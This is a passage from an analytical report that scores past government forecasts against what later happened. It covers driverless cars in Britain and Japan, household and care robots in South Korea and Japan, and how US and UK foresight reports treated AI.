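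In 2015, British officials said the country was "uniquely positioned" for testing, and they spent £19 million on trials in four places. Testing was legal, but it didn't lead to a public service. Officials planned to amend domestic rules by summer 2017 and hoped international rules would be amended by the end of 2018, but the first international rule for level 3 cars did not take effect until January 2021. Parliament settled insurance in 2018 and the harder question of who is legally to blame in the Automated Vehicles Act of May 2024, which the government planned to bring fully into force in the second half of 2027. The government also decided to allow pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026.

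Japanese officials underestimated the legal work. The March 2015 slide states that cars up to level 3 could probably be introduced under existing law. But according to JAMA, the Japanese carmakers' association, the government set out in April 2018 the legal changes that level 3 would need by 2020. The revised traffic and vehicle laws took effect in April 2020, and another change allowed level 4 services from April 2023.

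The first of these opened the following month in Eiheiji, a small town in Fukui prefecture. It uses carts like large golf buggies that run at up to 12 km/h along about two kilometres of a former railway. The 2016 planners also counted services with a remote operator, and by that looser definition the Eiheiji carts reached the goal within a few months of the end of 2020.

In *官民 ITS 構想・ロードマップ 2015* (2015), IT総合戦略本部 planned to use the Tokyo Olympics and Paralympics to present Japan's systems to foreign buyers. At the games, which the pandemic delayed to 2021, Toyota ran automated buses in the athletes' village with an operator on board each. One bus hit a visually impaired judo competitor, and Toyota suspended the service for several days.

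The dates that governments published for driverless cars were a poor guide to where the cars would appear. The first large driverless service began in the United States, even though the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had advised states against allowing any use beyond testing. NHTSA had also warned that early regulation could hold the technology back, and it left licensing to the states, some of which required very little.

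### Did governments copy the carmakers?

Carmakers and their suppliers often gave dates for automated driving on motorways. In 2012, Tier 1 suppliers, which sell parts directly to carmakers, predicted that highly automated driving would be possible from 2020 and fully automated driving from 2025. MarkLines' *Autonomous Driving Technology* (2014) reported that Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Honda all presented plans for autonomous highway driving by 2020 at a Tokyo conference in October 2014.

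France is the clearest example of the industry's influence on these forecasts. Its government wanted autonomous cars on the market before 2020 and chose Carlos Ghosn, the head of Renault and Nissan, to lead the plan. ERTRAC's date of 2020-25 matches the range that the European suppliers' association had already forecast for highly automated driving. Dokic and colleagues based their milestones on what companies told them. None of these documents was an independent check on the industry's optimism, but a minister reading several of them might easily have mistaken their agreement for confirmation.

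The order of events is less clear in Japan. The 2014 roadmap put level 3 in the early 2020s, a little later than the carmakers did. According to a chronology from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Toyota, Nissan and Honda announced plans in October 2015 for automated highway driving by 2020, Abe made his statement in November, and the new roadmap followed in May 2016. But Abe had already told a conference on 4 October that automated cars would be available in 2020, according to *C-ITS and Connected Automated Driving in Japan*. The companies had been promising automated cars by 2020 since 2013, and Abe also had that year's Olympics to prepare for, so he had two reasons to choose 2020.

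Official forecasts were more cautious about cars with no driver. Suppliers forecast them in cities for 2025, while Dokic and colleagues put the date at 2030. Japan chose the late 2020s or later, and British officials reported that most commentators expected none before the 2020s. This caution was sensible for private cars, which had not arrived by the suppliers' date, but it made the same forecasts too late for driverless taxis.

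In the table, the tenth year ends in 2024 for 2014 plans, 2025 for 2015 plans and 2026 for Japan's 2016 roadmap.

| Statement | Forecast date | Event that counts | Tenth year | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: level 3 cars on the market (goal) | 2020-24 | Honda Legend, March 2021 | Met | Met |
| Japan: level 3 with automatic merging (goal) | 2020-24 | None found | Not met | Not met |
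| Japan: fully automatic driving (goal) | Late 2020s or later | No closing date | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| Japan: driverless services in limited areas (goal) | 2020 | Eiheiji at level 4, May 2023 | Late | Late |
| France: French carmakers sell autonomous cars (goal) | Before 2020 | None found | Not met | Not met |
| Germany: highly automated autobahn driving "possible" | 2020 | Mercedes-Benz, 2022 | Late | Late |
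| ERTRAC: highly automated vehicles on the market | 2020-25 | Mercedes-Benz, 2022, at level 3 | Met | Met |
| EPoSS: level 3 at motorway speeds | 2022 | None found at up to 130 km/h | Not met | Not met |
| EPoSS: level 4 on motorways in private cars | 2025 | None found | Not met | Not met |
| EPoSS: level 4 in cities, anywhere in the world | 2030 | Phoenix, October 2020 | Met | Met |
| EPoSS: level 4 in European cities | 2030 | Trials only, window still open | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
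| Britain: no car drives itself everywhere before the 2020s | 2019 | None appeared | Met | Met |
| Britain: domestic rules amended (plan) | 2017 | Acts of 2018 and 2024 | Late | Late |
| Britain: international rules amended (goal) | 2018 | UN rule for level 3, January 2021 | Late | Late |

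## Household robots in Japanese and South Korean plans

In the 2000s, officials in Seoul and Tokyo expected household robots to be common by 2020 or 2025. South Korea wanted a new industry that would use its fast broadband, and Japan wanted help caring for its old people. But a household robot has to work among the furniture, stairs, pets and laundry of whatever home its owner has, whereas Waymo can choose which streets its taxis use.

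### A robot in every South Korean home

The South Korean aim came from the Ministry of Information and Communication, and journalists differed over how firm it was. The Kurzweil Library's *In a Wired South Korea, Robots Will Feel Right at Home* (2006), a summary of a *New York Times* article, reported a plan to put a robot in every household between 2015 and 2020. United Press International's *Robots to do household work in S. Korea* (July 2006) reported that the ministry "wants" one in every home by 2020. According to the South China Morning Post's *I, robot*, the government "predicts" that every household will own at least one by then. This report defines these as a plan, a goal and a forecast, respectively, but all three end in 2020, so one verdict can cover them.

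The ministry called its machine a "ubiquitous robotic companion". *In 2020, every Korean household will have a robot*, a post on the blog We Make Money Not Art, reports that the minister, Chin Dae-je, said the robots could be cheap because most of their software would run over the internet. They would cost between $1,000 and $2,000. A trial planned for autumn 2006 would place five types of wheeled robot in 1,000 homes and 40 kindergartens. The robots would clean, look after pets, read to children and identify visitors, and people would control half of them by mobile phone.

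This design saved money on computing, which was getting cheaper anyway, but did not make robots better at handling objects. Most of the other jobs turned out not to need a robot. A smart speaker can read to a child, and a camera linked to a phone can show who is at the door.

Cleaning was the remaining task. Samsung was already selling a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner, 30 centimetres wide, for 800,000 won. The goal was at least conceivable if such machines count as robots, but South Korea had about 21 million households in 2020 and bought perhaps a few hundred thousand robot cleaners a year. Even at 400,000 a year, five years of sales would have reached only two million homes, less than a tenth of the total.

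By 2020 officials were planning on a much smaller scale. *Government Supports Distribution of 1,500 Robots for Manufacturing and Service Industries* (Moon, 2020) reported that the industry ministry would support 1,500 robots that year, in factories and in four service sectors, including care. The next year's figure was about 1,700 (Joo, 2021, *217 Billion KRW Invested in Robot R&D This Year*). *US$ 316M investment in Korean robotics* (Robohub, 2012) describes a 2012 plan to expand the whole robot industry, including home assistance robots, from 2 trillion won to 25 trillion by 2022. That plan also failed, as the industry's sales in 2022 were about 5.9 trillion won. South Korea's robots went into factories instead of homes, and the country came to have more industrial robots per factory worker than any other.

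### Japan's picture of 2025

In 2005, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) forecast that by 2025 the country would have household robot nurses able to help lift old people from their beds into wheelchairs. The forecast was part of a 200-page technology roadmap whose predictions officials called mostly down-to-earth, according to a news story reposted in robolextech's *Robot Nurses in the Roadmap* (2005).

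Two years later the first cabinet of Shinzo Abe published Innovation 25, a national strategy up to 2025. Kurokawa chaired the strategy council and oversaw the interim version. In *Interim report of "Innovation 25"*, he wrote that this version included a day in the life of the Innove family, an imagined Japanese household of 2025 with a robot that helps around the house.

It is debatable whether this was a forecast. Sanae Takaichi, the minister in charge, described it as a goal in the preface to the interim report, writing that it showed the Japan "we want to build, step-by-step, over the next 20 years" and was not a mere "dream" or "future prediction" (Innovation 25 Strategy Council, 2007). But the final text, the Government of Japan's *Long-term Strategic Guidelines "Innovation 25"* (2007), describes its images of 2025 as "foreseeable", which is closer to a forecast. The cabinet presented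 no other future, so it is fair to score this one.

The final text is vaguer than the family story. In one sentence, a home network and robots "programmed" with artificial intelligence have cut the time spent on housework. In another, advanced care robots, regenerative medicine and a drug for dementia are together expected to sharply reduce the number of bedridden people and ease carers' work.

Robots that do general chores aren't in routine use. The housework sentence could still count as true today, since many robot vacuum cleaners connect to the home network, use image recognition to avoid cables and shoes, and save their owners some time. But people who read about the Innove family in 2007 are unlikely to have pictured a vacuum cleaner. Carers have also had little relief. METI cited an estimate that Japan would be short of about 550,000 care workers in 2025.

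Innovation 25 was right about automatic translation. It predicted that the technology would spread until people could communicate with anyone in the world, and phones now translate speech and text between most major languages. Translation software learns from text that people have already written, whereas robots had no comparable stock of examples. A company can also copy a finished translation program to a billion phones.

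The most extravagant forecast came in 2009, when officials expected Japan's robot market to reach about 6.2 trillion yen in 2025, including 4.2 trillion linked to day care and nursing, according to The Japan Times (2009).

### The 2015 strategy and its targets for 2020

Expectations for care had fallen a long way by February 2015, when the cabinet's economic revival office published Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization's *New Robot Strategy* (2015). Its goal for care robots was sales of 50 billion yen in 2020, one 84th of the 2009 forecast for 2025. (One page of the English translation calls these machines "surgical robots", but the timetable near the end calls them nursing-care robots.)

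The strategy was much more specific than Innovation 25. It set these goals for 2020, among others:

- The market for robots outside manufacturing would grow 20-fold, from 60 billion yen to 1.2 trillion.
- Robots would remove the risk of back injury when carers move people.
- The share of carers willing to use robots would rise from 59.8 percent to 80 percent.
- Self-driving tractors would be at work in fields, and farming, fishing, forestry and food companies would have at least 20 new types of robot.
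- Robots would do 25 percent of assembly work in large firms and 10 percent in smaller ones.
- In warehouses, about 30 percent of picking, sorting and checking would use robots, up from almost none.

The paper was also more realistic about the technology. It noted that some people saw a "huge limit" to what robots could do compared with humans in varied situations, and it expected no dramatic leap in the medium term. It said a humanoid that could lift a patient in its arms might be possible but that care homes could not afford it, so it preferred simple devices with only the functions a carer needs. A footnote separated tasks that are easy for both people and robots, such as carrying goods, from tasks that are easy for people but hard for robots, and said the second kind would bring benefits only over a long time.

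They also proposed that cars, household appliances, phones and even houses might come to count as robots, which would have made any target for the size of the robot market much easier to hit.

The tractor goal was met. In 2017 Kubota began limited sales of a tractor that works a field with nobody aboard while a farmer watches, and two competitors followed in 2018. Tractors work on large, flat, private land and can be located by satellite.

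The market goals were not met. Japanese makers' orders for industrial robots, including exports, first passed a trillion yen in 2021, and the market outside manufacturing stayed small. Estimates of the care-robot market for around 2020 were a few billion yen a year. In a 2020 review of its care-robot programme, which spent 11.1 billion yen between 2013 and 2017, METI named three obstacles it had set out to overcome: companies could not see a market, the devices needed special care in development, and users' opinions rarely reached the engineers.

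Progress in factories is harder to judge because no published count matches the assembly goals. METI (2019) reported that Japan had 332 industrial robots per 10,000 workers in 2012 and 308 in 2017, and that it had fallen from second to fourth in the world. Only 2015 to 2017 fall within the strategy's period, but there was no sign of a surge in those years.

Mori (2020), a researcher at a machinery industry institute, wrote that the promised "robot revolution" could hardly be said to have happened. Japan's *AI Robotics Strategy* (2026) acknowledged that adoption had not spread as far as officials had hoped. It attributed this to a shortage of firms able to install and maintain robots in new kinds of workplace, and to too little demand to justify mass production. It did not compare the results with the 2020 targets.

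### What people bought

Floor cleaners are the only household robots that have sold in very large numbers. The market researcher IDC counted about 20.6 million shipped worldwide in 2024. Few of the successful brands are Japanese. SoftBank began selling its talking robot Pepper to Japanese families in 2015 and had made only about 27,000 when it paused production in 2020. There is also a growing market for robots that do no work. Kids Web Japan describes one that is as warm as a child and that owners dress and put to bed.

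The successful care products are mostly sensors. A 2022 health ministry survey found monitoring devices, such as bed sensors that alert staff when a resident gets up, in about 30 percent of residential care facilities, and devices that help to move people in about 10 percent. The ministries' definition of a care robot includes bed sensors, though these have little in common with the robot nurse in the 2005 roadmap.

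In 2009, 16 years before METI's forecast date, the Japanese research institute RIKEN showed a robot that lifted a person from a bed and set them down in a wheelchair. It never became a product that care homes could buy. Waseda University in Tokyo is now developing AIREC, a humanoid robot for care. In April 2025 it showed AIREC helping someone put on socks and taking laundry out of a washing machine, according to the university's *We participated in the public symposium for Moonshot Goal 3* (2025). Shigeki Sugano, who leads the work, told Reuters that year that such a robot might be ready for care facilities around 2030, at no less than 10 million yen. That is five years after METI's date, and for institutions instead of homes.

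In October 2025 the company 1X opened orders for NEO, a $20,000 home humanoid, and promised the first deliveries for 2026. If NEO has not learned a chore, an employee can steer it remotely with the owner's consent. In China, Unitree and Astribot are developing robots that could help with housework, according to Monash University. Japanese makers mostly aim at workplaces. At a Tokyo exhibition in December 2025, Kawasaki's humanoid put out a fire and moved a 30-kilogram shelf, and a Yaskawa robot tidied an office (The Nation's *Cutting-edge humanoid robots on display at Tokyo show*, 2025). In April 2026 the start-up donut robotics showed its own humanoid at another Tokyo event, and Tokyo Updates' *A Japanese Robotics Startup Looks Ahead to the Humanoid Age* (2026) presented it as a glimpse of the future. None of these robots is known to be in routine use in ordinary homes on any scale.

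### Why homes are hard

Traditional industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has taught them. This works because the factory is built around the robot, and each part arrives in the same place and at the same angle. A home is not built around a robot, and the people who live there move the chairs, leave a bag in the hall and put a glass where a plate was yesterday.

Moving around the home is the easier half of a household robot's job. A floor cleaner can manage it because it is low and light enough to bump into a table leg without doing damage, and a missed corner matters little. A robot tall enough to reach a shelf can fall over, possibly onto a child. Stairs and raised thresholds stop robots with small wheels, and all the South Korean trial robots had wheels.

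Grasping is harder because a robot has to find the object, judge its shape, weight and slipperiness, and adjust its grip as the object moves. People do much of this by touch, which robots have mostly lacked. Clothes are especially difficult because they have no fixed shape, so the same shirt looks different to a camera each time it lands in the basket. Lifting a person involves all of these difficulties, and a robot strong enough to do it could also injure the person.

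Chores also take many steps. If clearing a table takes 20 separate actions and the robot succeeds at each one 98 percent of the time, it finishes the job only about two times in three (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67), assuming the actions are independent and it can't recover from a mistake. To finish 98 percent of the time, it needs 99.9 percent reliability on every action. A laboratory can film only the successful attempts, so its videos may not show how often the robot would fail in a home.

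Planners had some warning. In 2001 the Japan Robot Association's *Summary Report on Technology Strategy* rated Japan as strong in manipulation and movement but clearly behind the United States in intelligent software. A Japan Economic Foundation article on METI's care-robot project of 2005 to 2007 advised makers to limit each robot to the job it did best, as the makers of office-cleaning robots had done. The robots that sold were limited in this way, whereas the Innove family's robot would have done many jobs.

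### What learned control has changed

Since about 2024, engineers have increasingly trained robots instead of programming each movement. In imitation learning, a person steers the robot through a task many times, and a neural network learns to produce similar movements from camera images. In reinforcement learning, the robot improves by trial and error, often in simulation. Newer systems, called vision-language-action models, combine such training with a model already trained on images and text, so a robot can connect an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" with an object it hasn't handled before.

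The American company Physical Intelligence showed in October 2024 that one such model could fold laundry and clear tables with several kinds of robot. The model's successor, in April 2025, tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It often made mistakes, but the older method could hardly have attempted these rooms, since no engineer had prepared them.

In its 2026 strategy, the Japanese government described robots that learn from data as a likely structural change, because they can adapt to a new site with more data instead of fresh engineering. It listed safety, reliability, long tasks and who is responsible when something goes wrong among the unsolved problems. Training data is another constraint. Language models could be trained on text from the web, but data on manual work has to be collected, and skills learned in simulation don't always transfer to real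 rooms. At Miraikan, a science museum in Tokyo, researchers are still training general-purpose robots in simulated everyday settings, partly by letting visitors operate them remotely.

Japan's government has given housework low priority. Its strategy puts eight tasks first, all based on patrolling and moving things, such as inspection, transport and cleaning, and leaves "finger work" for the medium to long term. At a panel in February 2026, one member said that even picking mixed items in a warehouse was close to finger work (METI's *第２回 AI ロボティクス戦略検討会議 議事要旨*, 2026). In a later policy summary, the government aims for around 10 million AI robots by 2040 in 18 fields, which do not include housework (Cabinet Secretariat's *AIロボティクス戦略に基づく主要政策パッケージ*). Sanae Takaichi, the minister who presented the Innove family, is now prime minister, according to minutes of a July 2026 government meeting, and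 her government no longer sets a date for the family's robot.

### Japan's Delphi surveys

Although Innovation 25 included a family story, it also drew on 385 responses from the public, 2,200 proposals from members of the Science Council of Japan, and a two-year national technology survey, begun in fiscal 2003 and involving 2,500 experts.

That survey belongs to a series that the government began around 1970 and has repeated about every five years. The surveys use the Delphi method, which the American research institute RAND developed in the 1950s. The organisers write hundreds of short statements, each describing a future technology, and ask experts when it will arrive. Experts answer anonymously, see the spread of answers, and may then keep or change their dates. The published result for each statement is a median year with the range covering the middle half of the answers. Experts can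 also answer that a technology will never arrive. In the survey that fed into Innovation 25, they gave one date for when a technology would work and another for when society would use it, much like this report's distinction between *demonstrated* and *fielded*.

The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), which runs the surveys, later has specialists sort the old statements into fully realised, partly realised and not realised. In the early surveys, roughly two thirds to 70 percent of the statements had come true at least in part after two decades or more. Fewer than a third of the statements in the first survey had been fully realised.

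The higher figure is generous because it includes partial successes, and a robot vacuum cleaner could easily make a statement about household robots "partly realised". It also mostly measures whether a technology exists when the specialists check, so one that came ten years late can still count. By that rule, Innovation 25's forecast of a housework robot would count too. The rates cover whole surveys or broad fields, in which home robots and AI are a few statements among many, so they don't show whether the experts dated these machines better than the ministers did.

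The survey is still the better way to forecast. Its statements stay fixed, so later checkers can't count a bed sensor as a robot nurse without recording a partial result. It also shows how much the experts disagreed and how long they expected a working machine to take to become common. NISTEP has some interest in a good score and picks the checkers, but it publishes its failures along with its successes. The Cabinet Office had the survey available in 2007, but it merged the separate dates and ranges into one picture of 2025 and left out the doubts that readers needed.

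In the table, the tenth year ends in 2015 for METI's roadmap, 2016 for South Korea's household goal, 2017 for Innovation 25, 2019 for the 2009 market forecast, 2022 for South Korea's industry plan, and 2025 for Japan's 2015 strategy.

| Statement | Forecast date | Event that counts | Tenth year | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METI: household robots help lift people into wheelchairs | 2025 | None found in routine home use | Cannot be scored | Not met |
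| South Korea: a robot in every home (goal) | 2020 | Robot cleaners in a minority of homes | Cannot be scored | Not met |
| Innovation 25: networked robots cut housework, floor cleaners allowed (goal) | 2025 | Connected robot vacuum cleaners | Met | Met |
| Innovation 25: the same, for a robot that does general chores (goal) | 2025 | None found in routine use | Cannot be scored | Not met |
| Innovation 25: automatic translation spreads (goal) | 2025 | Translation on phones | Cannot be scored | Met |
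| Japanese robot market of 6.2 trillion yen | 2025 | Market far smaller | Cannot be scored | Not met |
| South Korea: robot industry of 25 trillion won (goal) | 2022 | About 5.9 trillion won | Not met | Not met |
| Japan: 1.2 trillion yen market outside manufacturing (goal) | 2020 | Market stayed small | Not met | Not met |
| Japan: care-robot sales of 50 billion yen (goal) | 2020 | A few billion yen | Not met | Not met |
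| Japan: self-driving tractors in fields (goal) | 2020 | Kubota, 2017 | Met | Met |
| Japan: robots do 25 percent of assembly in large firms (goal) | 2020 | No matching count | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| Japan: robots in 30 percent of warehouse picking and checking (goal) | 2020 | No matching count | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |

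## General foresight reports and what they said about AI

American and British foresight offices covered as many fields of technology as Japan's Delphi surveys, but they mostly described trends and collected few predicted dates. A minister without time to read separate roadmaps for drones and cars was most likely to learn about AI from one of these general reports.

### Six reports and their disclaimers

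The US National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts who advise the director of national intelligence, commissioned or published four of the six reports examined here. It commissioned RAND's *The Global Technology Revolution 2020, In-Depth Analyses* (2006), which researchers prepared between June 2004 and August 2005. It hired the consultancy SRI Consulting Business Intelligence to pick six civil technologies that might strengthen or weaken the United States, and published the result as *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008). The other two, *Global Trends 2025* (2008) and *Global Trends 2030* (2012), belong to the Council's own series on the future of the world.

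The two British reports had narrower purposes. The Government Office for Science's *Technology and Innovation Futures* (2010) aimed to identify technologies that could bring economic growth in the 2020s. The Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2014) covered the period to 2045 to give policymakers context for long-term decisions.

Several of these teams denied that they were forecasting. RAND's researchers called their work "foresights (not predictions or forecasts)", and the Council's analysts called predicting the future "an impossible feat". But RAND's researchers also wrote sentences that begin "By 2020, we can expect", which this report counts as forecasts despite the disclaimer. The other reports make far fewer claims that can be checked. For instance, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends (fourth edition)*, published in 2010, describes the years to 2040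 as a time of transition and uncertainty, a description that no event could prove wrong.

### RAND's 56 applications

RAND rated 56 possible applications of technology on two scales, each from minus two to plus two. One measured whether the application would be ready to sell on a significant scale by 2020, and the other whether markets and public policy would let it spread. RAND then added one point for each sector of society the application would affect, out of 12, and one more if it would spread worldwide. Cheap solar power scored 12 and hybrid cars scored 7. RAND analyzed in detail the 16 applications that scored 6 or more.

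None of the 56 is artificial intelligence in its own right. Five are robots, and none of the five reached the detailed analysis.

| Application | Ready by 2020? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial drones | Uncertain | 4 |
| Military robots | Uncertain | 1 |
| Hospital robots | Uncertain | 1 |
| Human-like robot that stands in for its owner | Highly unlikely | -1 |
| Robotic scientist | Unlikely | -2 |

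The rating for military robots is odd, since armed Predators had been attacking targets since 2001. The researchers may have meant machines that fight without a pilot, but they defined the application simply as the use of robotic systems in military engagements. They expected commercial drones to serve only a niche market, but by 2020 Americans had registered several hundred thousand of them.

The robotic scientist, a machine that devises and runs its own experiments, had the lowest score. In the journal *Nature* in January 2004, Ross King and colleagues in Britain had already described one that tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes. The rating was still correct, because nobody was selling such machines on any scale in 2020. The judgement that a robotic scientist would affect only one sector, health, was weaker.

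### Language, speech and pictures

RAND's researchers were most wrong about language. They wrote that machine translation and similar techniques "will likely never" capture the subtler qualities of speech and writing. They added that software might produce directions for using equipment but would not analyse the implications of e-mails.

The claim about e-mails began to fail within ten years. In November 2015 Google added a feature to its mail service that reads an incoming message and suggests short replies. Language models now summarise long exchanges, work out what the sender wants and draft an answer. People can still argue about how well they handle nuance, but "never" was too strong. The claim was based on the idea that computers help only with things that people can easily express as quantities. Neural networks got round this by learning from large amounts of text how to represent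 words as lists of numbers.

The same researchers were more hopeful elsewhere, listing "natural language translation and interfaces" among the results of a continued boom in information technology. They also expected engineers to pay more attention by 2020 to tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot state as rules. That fairly describes what machine learning turned out to be good at, although the researchers did not connect tacit knowledge with AI.

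They rated hands-free computing, which included voice recognition, as uncertain for 2020. Apple put a voice assistant on its phones in 2011, and in October 2016 Microsoft announced a system that transcribed telephone conversations with about the same accuracy as professional transcribers.

Their forecasts about pictures were better. They thought searching for pictures by example might be feasible by 2020, and Google offered this in 2011. They listed accuracy as a weakness of face recognition, which was true then. The US standards institute NIST later found that the best programs failed in 4 percent of searches in 2014 but only 0.2 percent in 2018, mainly because developers had switched to neural networks. The researchers also correctly expected that most biometric systems would confirm a claimed identity, as phones and passport gates do, rather than pick a stranger out of a crowd.

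However, they wrongly thought AI was advancing more slowly than robotics, and expected robots that "look and move in very human ways" by 2020. In the main chapter they were less sure, and listed such robots as a wildcard. By 2020 software could translate, transcribe speech and write passable paragraphs, but no robot both looked and moved like a person. In November 2025 the Chinese carmaker XPeng showed a humanoid that still had a screen for a face but walked so naturally that viewers suspected a person was inside. Staff cut open the covering of its leg to prove otherwise.

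### Robots in service jobs

In 2008, consultants to the National Intelligence Council named service robotics as one of the six civil technologies with the greatest potential to disrupt US security interests through 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Robotic tech is potential wild card in U.S. security* (2008). The others were drugs and treatments for ageing, energy storage, biofuels, clean coal, and the internet of things, which connects everyday objects to networks.

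The Council's analysts included the idea in *Global Trends 2025* seven months later. According to Computerworld's *Agency sees robots replacing humans in service jobs by 2025* (2008), they thought robots might be able to replace people in low-skill service work by 2025. Writers Write's *U.S. Agency Sees Robots Disrupting Unskilled Labor Markets by 2025* (2008) added that robots might also help care for old people.

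Some of the work did change, mostly without robots. Many fast-food customers now order on a touchscreen. In 2024 McDonald's ended a trial of AI voice ordering at more than 100 drive-throughs, while other chains continued theirs. Robots clean floors in shops and carry plates in some restaurants, but they have not taken over any large low-skill occupation. Most care robots are sensors, as Japan's experience showed.

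*Global Trends 2025* also directed attention to the wrong workers. Language models are best at desk work such as writing, translating, answering customers' questions and programming. A government that read the report and prepared to retrain kitchen staff and cleaners would have overlooked translators and junior programmers.

### What the reports left out

Five developments between 2012 and 2026 mattered most to a reader who wanted to understand AI:

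- **Deep learning.** From 2012 it rapidly overtook other methods of recognising images and speech.
- **General-purpose language models.** Programs trained to predict text turned out to be able to do many tasks that nobody had trained them for individually.
- **Image and text generation.** By 2022 the public could have a program draw a picture or write an essay on request.
- **AI that writes software.** Programs progressed from finishing a line of code to completing whole projects.
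- **AI that proves theorems.** By 2026 AI was settling problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

The table shows whether each report named the development, hinted at it by mentioning a component of it or something closely related, or left it out. It covers only the reports' lists, ratings and main themes, because a passing remark deep in an annex would be unlikely to alert a minister.

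| Development | RAND, 2006 | Disruptive technologies, 2008 | Global Trends, 2008 | British technology futures, 2010 | Global Trends, 2012 | British defence trends, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | Hinted at | Absent | Absent | Absent | Hinted at | Hinted at |
| General-purpose language models | Hinted at | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Image and text generation | Hinted at | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
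| AI that writes software | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| AI that proves theorems | Hinted at | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Most of these marks are generous. RAND earns its marks for data mining, language interfaces, automatic instructions for equipment, and the robotic scientist. *Global Trends 2030* earns one for deep learning because it covered the technologies that deep learning relies on. *Reflections on Global Trends 2030* (Cannon, 2014) lists the report's four groups of technologies, one of which contained big data and cheap processing and storage, and another robotics and 3D printing. Deep learning connects these two groups because it uses data and processing to automate work. The British defence report earns its mark because automation and work was one of its 13 themes, according to the British Cabinet Office's *Horizon scanning global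 strategic trends* (2014).

Out-Law's *Goverment report urges data transformation and manufacture on demand* describes British technology officials' view that data would become more useful as people categorised it and linked it to other data. On this view, people have to organise information before machines can use it, which now looks almost like the opposite of deep learning. Language models, for example, learned mainly from ordinary text that nobody had labelled.

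In January 2013, David Willetts, the science minister who had introduced the 2012 edition of *Technology and Innovation Futures*, announced eight technologies for Britain to back. His list included big data and robotics but not AI.

### What researchers were saying at the time

The argument that nobody could have known is a weak defence of these reports on deep learning and a much stronger one on what came after it.

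In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft tested several learning programs on choosing between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". As they increased the training text to a billion words, all the programs kept improving, and the choice of program mattered less than the amount of text. Banko and Brill suggested that researchers might do better to spend money on collecting data than on refining methods. In 2005 Google, which had trained its translation software on vast amounts of text, came first in a US government test of translation from Arabic and Chinese. Both results were public before RAND published its remark about machine translation.

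Evidence about neural networks came slightly later. In July 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov wrote in *Science* that one kind of deep network had always been expected to work well if computers were fast enough, data sets big enough and the starting settings good enough, and that all three conditions now held. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng reported that graphics chips could train large networks up to 70 times as fast as an ordinary processor. The same year Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate ones with less.

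The decisive result came in autumn 2012, when a network from Hinton's group in Toronto, trained on two graphics cards, won an image-recognition contest. The right label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entry. The *New York Times* covered deep learning in November, a few weeks before the Council released *Global Trends 2030*. A report of that size takes many months to prepare, so its analysts can hardly be blamed for missing the contest, but they had also missed six years of earlier papers. The British defence team had until June 2014 to take the result into account.

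Some people had also predicted when human-level AI would arrive. Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted it for 2029, based on the growth of computing power. Pentagon planners used the same trend that year to estimate when a human-equivalent computer would arrive. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote at the end of 2011 that he expected human-level AI around 2028. Most of their colleagues thought these predictions eccentric, and officials had reason to be sceptical.

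Specialists also forecast later developments poorly. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Their typical forecast was that AI would write high-school essays as well as people by 2026 and would need more than 40 years to do mathematical research. Chatbots were writing acceptable essays by the end of 2022. Since specialists were this far off four years after the Toronto result, it would be unreasonable to expect a foresight office in 2008 to have described a general-purpose language model.

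### Experts, method or the state of knowledge

The choice of experts explains much of what the 2006 report missed. In the acknowledgements, RAND thanks nine specialists on regions of the world and one colleague for discussions of quantum computing, but nobody for advice on AI. The information technology appendix has about three pages on biometrics, but its forecasts for 2020 include only one sentence about progress in AI, supported by one reference from 2003.

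The British offices consulted more widely, but among generalists. The Government Office for Science based its 2010 report on workshops. A team of military officers and officials wrote the defence series, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends 2007-2036* (2007) describes more than a year of research by the team. For the 2014 edition, directors from across Whitehall heard a presentation and added their departments' views. This consultation probably improved the passages on cities and population, but it was unlikely to include anyone who had read a paper on training neural networks with graphics chips.

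RAND's researchers did not list a program that could read, write and reason about any subject, and their scoring method does not explain the omission. The method subtracts points from unlikely technologies, but it could accommodate them, as the entries for quantum computers and human-like stand-ins show. If the researchers had rated such a program highly unlikely by 2020 (minus two) and expected it to raise serious policy issues (minus one), it would still have reached the cut-off of 6 by affecting nine of the 12 sectors, and it might well have affected all of them.

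All six teams sorted technology by field or application, such as materials, manufacturing or service robots. This left no obvious place for general-purpose AI, because it can be used for many jobs. The clearest example is from 2012, when the Council put the data in one group and the machines in another.

Given what was known at the time, the reports could therefore reasonably omit language models, generated images, and software that writes code or proves theorems. But machine learning already worked well enough in 2006 that it should have been included among the 56 applications. Foresight teams that refuse to predict have even less excuse for omissions, because they can list a possibility without claiming that it is likely.

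The offices later caught up. In January 2017 the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* warned that automation and AI threatened to change industries quickly. The Government Office for Science's *Technology and Innovation Futures* (2017) referred readers to a separate government report on AI. According to a summary by the Centre for Policy Futures at the University of Queensland, work on the next British defence edition described AI as "coming of age" and machines as taking over many mid-skilled jobs. These warnings came at least four years after the Toronto result, when AI was already in the newspapers, but they were still useful because they preceded the public arrival of chatbots by about five years.

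In the table, the tenth year after publication ends in 2016 for the RAND report, 2018 for the two 2008 reports, 2020 for the British technology report, 2022 for *Global Trends 2030* and 2024 for the British defence report.

| Statement | Forecast date | Event that counts | Tenth year | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND: people "may" be able to search for pictures by example | 2020 | Google, 2011 | Met | Met |
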